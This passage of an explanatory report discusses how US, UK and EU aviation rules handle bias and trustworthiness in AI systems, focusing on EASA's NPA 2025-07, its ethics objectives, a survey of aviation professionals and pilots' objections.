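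The duty to search suits older clinical formulas, some of which adjusted a patient's result for race, better than it suits image analysis. Stroke software that processes only a scan doesn't use ethnic origin as an input, so the duty would not cover it, even if it missed strokes far more often in one ethnic group. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but somebody would first have to discover the disparity.

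The second rule applied from January 2025 to companies that want federal certification for their health record systems. A company that supplies a predictive tool with its system must let users see 31 items of information about the tool, including its purpose, the data behind it, how the developer dealt with bias, and the results of any tests of validity and fairness. The company can report that an item of test information is missing, so the rule makes some evidence visible but does not require that evidence to be good.

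Federal policy has since moved away from both rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against practices that have unequal effects but no discriminatory intent. Bias in software usually arises without such intent. In December 2025 the department proposed to abolish the requirement to provide the 31 items, as part of a plan to cut costs for software companies. By then neither rule had been in full operation for a year, so there was little evidence of whether either made care fairer.

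### Britain's reliance on existing law

The British government chose not to pass a general AI law. In a 2023 policy paper, it gave regulators five principles to apply within their existing powers: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. The principles have no legal force of their own. The government encourages companies to buy or carry out assurance, and publishes techniques they could use.

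Older laws can require evidence of fairness. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must properly consider the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police used live face recognition in public places from 2017, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took the force to court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had broken this duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The software's maker had refused to reveal its training data for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police from their duty.

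The court ruled against the police because they had not tried to find out whether the software was biased, though it did not find that it was. An NHS trust that buys stroke software has the same duty, so it ought to ask the maker for miss rates by ethnic group. But no regulator has to see the maker's answer before the software goes into use, and a private citizen had to spend about two years in a legal dispute to enforce the duty against the police.

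## Aviation's proposed rules for AI trustworthiness

EASA, the European aviation regulator, already decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to fly. It has proposed rules that would also require applicants to deal with unfair bias, privacy and the skills of pilots and air traffic controllers. If the rules take effect, a regulator that can refuse a system will consider several wider properties as well as safety. South Wales Police, by contrast, could start using face recognition software without any authority approving it first.

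### How the AI Act reaches aviation

Aircraft belong to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act applies to them only through aviation law. Article 108 of the Act adds a paragraph to several articles of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's main aviation law. Under that paragraph, when the European Commission writes detailed rules under those articles about AI systems that are safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". Article 108 originally covered aircraft design, air traffic management and drones. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added the same paragraph to seven more articles, on subjects such as airline operations, airports, and the training and medical assessment of pilots and controllers. They called this a "technical correction", according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

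The duty to consider the Act's requirements falls on the European Commission. An aircraft maker that ignores the Act's article on biased data breaks no aviation rule until aviation law contains an equivalent requirement. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note, future technical rules for aviation and other sectors will progressively integrate the Act's requirements. That forecast is reasonable, but the wording would allow the Commission to integrate less. A court could probably annul a rule if the Commission had never considered the requirements, but it would struggle to decide how much of the Act's bias requirement the rule must keep. The machinery law is worded more firmly, since new rules under it must "reflect" the relevant articles.

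The amendment also keeps aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures. Before anyone uses a system, aviation inspectors would therefore judge whether it meets any new requirement on bias. Under the AI Act, makers of hiring software judge this themselves.

Some AI in aviation falls under the Act directly, because the special treatment covers only AI that is high-risk as part of an aircraft or another regulated product. If an airline uses software to assign crew to flights according to their behaviour or personal traits, the software probably counts as high-risk under Annex III, which includes the management of workers. Its maker would have to meet the Act's requirements from December 2027, usually without an outside check. The airline could then have one AI system that EASA examines for bias and another that no outside body examines before use.

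### What EASA has proposed

EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and expects it to maintain the present level of safety while helping innovation and efficiency. The proposal covers systems that learn from data and either assist people or work alongside them. Its main subjects are AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

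EASA classifies AI systems by the role left to the human. For a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarised the levels. The examples here imagine tools for an air traffic control centre:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorts old radar recordings for researchers |
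| 1 | Helps a person to understand a situation or decide | Warns a controller that two aircraft are converging |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Sends one aircraft a new heading while the controller watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human involvement at the time | Separates aircraft overnight with no controller present |

NPA 2025-07 deals with Levels 1 and 2. The level describes how much authority the system has, not how much damage it can do. A Level 1 tool that gives bad advice about fuel could be more dangerous than a Level 2 tool that adjusts the cabin lights. EASA therefore also considers the safety impact, as it does for conventional systems.

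The assurance part would require the same kind of learning assurance for the tool that warns of converging aircraft as for a runway detector. The organisation using the tool would also monitor it in service against measurable indicators. *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article in which EASA and several aviation organisations discuss the proposal, reports that it also includes EASA's early limits on machine learning in aircraft, which concern critical functions and learning in service.

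The human factors part concerns the controller, including what the tool should explain and when, how people and the tool share work, and what happens when either makes a mistake. A controller with 20 seconds to separate two aircraft can't read a page of explanation. EASA recognises that a human "in the loop" also needs training, usable alerts and a realistic way to take over.

EASA wants the assurance effort to be proportionate to the safety risk and to how heavily people rely on the system. This makes sense for software testing, but it could limit how much attention the wider properties get, because unfairness doesn't always increase with safety risk. For example, a tool that repeatedly gives one airline's flights the worst delays might be unfair without endangering anyone.

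### Which parts would bind anyone

The full title in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), a notice from the Czech aviation authority, refers to "detailed specifications" with "acceptable means of compliance and guidance material". These have different legal effects:

| Text | Who adopts it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on aviation | European Commission, or Parliament and Council | Binding |
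| Detailed specification | EASA | Binds an applicant once a regulation or a project's approval terms apply it |
| Acceptable means of compliance | EASA | One accepted way to comply, though an applicant can propose another |
| Guidance material | EASA | Explains the rules without adding a duty |

NPA 2025-07 contains only the last three kinds of text. Even if EASA adopted it unchanged, it would not by itself impose obligations on every maker of aviation AI. EASA told Halldale that a second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA's terms of reference for this work list the regulations it may amend, including those on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic services and airports.

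If the rule on bias were part of a specification that a regulation applies, an airline's supplier would have to satisfy it before approval. But if the specification required only an "ethics-based assessment", and bias appeared in the guidance on how to do one, the supplier could argue that it had complied with the specification by writing the assessment.

EASA can already impose similar requirements on individual projects through a "special condition", which it uses when a design contains technology that the existing rules do not cover. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is one such condition. It requires an applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the main chapter of EASA's concept paper on machine learning. In the paper's 2024 edition, that chapter includes ethics, so an objective on bias could bind a particular applicant, even though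 EASA says the 2024 paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance".

### The ethics objectives

The 2024 concept paper gives 38 pages to learning assurance, about 35 to human factors and seven to the ethics-based assessment, though an annex adds more than 20 pages of questions adapted from the EU expert group's checklist. Page counts are a crude measure, but they give a fair idea of where EASA had the most technical material.

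The assessment has eight objectives. David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, has shown what EASA planned to do with them in the new rules. The middle column of this table follows Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, and Waller, in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, which quotes four of the objectives:

| Objective in 2024 | What happened to it | What an inspector could check |
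|---|---|---|
| Carry out an ethics-based assessment | Kept, and related to the AI Act's article on risk management | Whether the applicant did it |
| Avoid human attachment, addiction and manipulation | Kept for Level 2 and above, with over-reliance moved to human factors | Whether there is "no risk" |
| Protect personal data | Probably kept | Compliance with data protection law |
| Avoid unfair bias | Kept, and tied to the AI Act's article on data | Whether bias "is avoided" |
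| Consider effects on society | Reduced to a ban on "socially unacceptable characteristics" at Level 2, with rules on how users interact with AI moved to explainability | Whether people find the system acceptable |
| Assess effects on the environment | Kept, as an analysis specific to AI | Whether the applicant did it |
| Find gaps in users' competence | Moved to human factors | Whether training covers the gaps |
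| Assess the risk of losing skills | Moved to human factors | Whether training counters the loss |

The fate of the privacy objective is the least certain. The four objectives that Waller quotes do not include it or the one on the environment. Dropping the privacy objective would matter less than dropping the one on bias, because the General Data Protection Regulation applies to airlines and their suppliers anyway.

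None of the eight has a pass-or-fail test comparable to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. For ethical and environmental assessments, an inspector can check only whether the applicant carried them out.

The attachment objective requires "no risk", which no trial can demonstrate. If none of 300 pilots in a trial became attached to an AI assistant, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Larger trials would lower that figure but not to zero. In practice an inspector would have to decide how small a risk to accept, and the objective gives no guidance on this.

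The bias objective has a similar gap. Suppose a speech recognition tool listens to pilots reading back their instructions and alerts the controller to any mistakes. It misses 5% of the mistakes by pilots whose accents are common in the training data and 15% of those by other pilots. Like the stroke software, it could still meet a safety limit on its overall miss rate. An inspector applying the bias objective would see the difference between the groups but have no limit to compare it with. The supplier could say that it had avoided bias as well as the available recordings allowed.

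In the summary of its framework, EASA asks for "evidence that the AI-based system performs its intended function safely and reliably" under AI assurance, but only for "consideration of fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence" under ethics, and a supplier can consider fairness thoroughly without changing the tool.

The FAA does not try to quantify crew errors. Regulators instead assess them partly by watching pilots use a new design in a simulator. Moving skill loss to human factors could therefore strengthen that objective. Airline pilots must already pass regular simulator checks, so aviation has a pass-or-fail test of individual skill that hospitals lack for radiologists. If pilots who use an AI landing aid begin to fail manual landings, the airline will notice. But the checks cover only selected manoeuvres, and a pilot can lose much skill before failing one.

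The move also changes why skill matters. In human factors, a controller's loss of skill matters because she may be unable to take over when the tool fails. Under an ethics objective, it could also matter because she has lost the expertise that gave her satisfying work and a chance of another job. That loss would remain even if the tool were so reliable that nobody ever needed to take over and the safety concern disappeared.

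EASA's concept papers are less weak on follow-up in service than many ethics schemes. They provide for organisations to assess the ethical aspects continuously, so a supplier could not treat the assessment as finished at approval. For the speech tool, this could mean comparing misses by accent every year. EASA would still have to specify what result requires action.

### What aviation professionals think

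EASA has tried to find out what people in aviation consider acceptable by asking them. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports a survey that ran for three weeks and closed in January 2024. It drew 231 valid responses from aviation professionals who worked with AI or were affected by it. They read eight invented scenarios and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for each on a scale from 1 to 7. Anyone who scored acceptance at 3 or below was asked to explain why. The average of the three ratings served as an ethical score. For six scenarios, respondents also said whether the matter needed regulation:

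| Scenario | Ethical score | Want regulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI allocates airport terminals to airlines | 4.88 | 80.5% |
| A controller works in a team with AI | 4.71 | 98.3% |
| AI assigns crew to flights using personal data | 4.56 | 82.7% |
| AI can take over and abort a landing | 4.46 | Not asked |
| AI recognises speech in radio calls | 4.43 | 87.9% |
| AI helps to decide whether an aircraft is fit to fly | 4.36 | Not asked |
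| AI monitors a pilot's body to estimate workload | 4.18 | 93.1% |
| AI does a controller's work and the controller loses skill | Lowest, with comfort at 3.62 | 89.2% |

The overall score was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4. Comfort averaged 4.58, acceptance 4.34 and trust 4.28. About three-quarters of respondents (171 of 231) rejected at least one scenario. Berlenga's interpretation, that most respondents had no clear opinion, fits these figures better than the "cautious optimism" EASA (2025) described in a press release.

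Their reasons went well beyond safety. Berlenga sorted 2,395 separate points from the written answers. About 30% concerned the AI system itself (including poor performance), 28% its effects on people, 11% the use of data, and 6% a threat to aviation safety. Some complaints about performance are also about safety, so the 6% understates concern about safety. But a regulator that looked only at accidents would miss many of the objections.

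Respondents also thought that responsibility should rest mainly with the organisation that deploys the system. When they were asked who should be accountable, 39% of their answers named that organisation and 6% named the person using the system.

The sample was small and selective. EASA recruited through its own AI community and online channels, about 81% of respondents were men, and 76% worked directly with AI. People with strong views were probably more likely to answer. Respondents also reacted to short scenarios, and a pilot may feel differently after a year with a real system. Passengers did not take part, though EASA planned a second survey of the general public.

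Surveys like this could help EASA apply its rule against socially unacceptable systems, but only if it decides whose opinion counts and what score is too low. Pilots might reject a body monitor that passengers want, and no published limit determines whether body monitoring's score of 4.18 is acceptable. The terminal scenario, in which the AI could be biased against some airlines, got the highest score, perhaps because few respondents would suffer from the bias.

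### Objections and the next steps

The strongest published objection comes from the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That position conflicts with Level 2, where the AI makes some decisions automatically while a person oversees it.

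The disagreement depends partly on whether somebody who can cancel a decision has made it. A pilot who has two seconds to object after the AI begins to abort a landing has mostly formal authority, but if the AI proposes a new route and waits a minute, the pilot can weigh the proposal. EASA responds that it will keep AI out of the most critical functions at first, require explanations that operators can use, and design for safe human intervention. With these limits, EASA reduces the danger without accepting the ECA's principle.

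The ECA also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft and air traffic control if nobody can follow how they reach a decision. EASA makes a weaker demand, for an explanation suited to the user and the situation. A neural network might meet it by giving a controller a clear reason for a warning, even if its internal calculations remain obscure.

The association's demands on data go further than EASA's ethics objectives. It wants manufacturers to use pilots' data only with their collective consent, and to give pilots a share of any commercial benefit. EASA told Halldale that its proposal strongly emphasises bias, fairness and ethics where personal data are involved, but it did not respond to the demand for payment, which is closer to a labour dispute than to a matter an aviation inspector could settle.

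Other organisations were more positive. The regulatory team at CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, described the proposal as high-level requirements meant to support the use of AI across aviation. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez advised schools to concentrate on Level 1 for now. He said EASA expected no approvals of Level 2 systems before 2035, which would mean the rules on attachment and social acceptability apply to few systems for years.

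Public comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The second proposal, which would apply the framework to each area of aviation, was originally due in 2026, as Unmanned Airspace reported when the consultation opened. EASA had not yet published it in September.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft third edition of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the technical guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules and facts) and Level 3 systems, including operations where the human is remote or absent. Several of the ethics objectives assume that a person works beside the machine and might become attached to it or lose skill. Accountability for the system's decisions is more pressing when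 nobody is there, and EASA still lists it among the questions for authorities to ask applicants.
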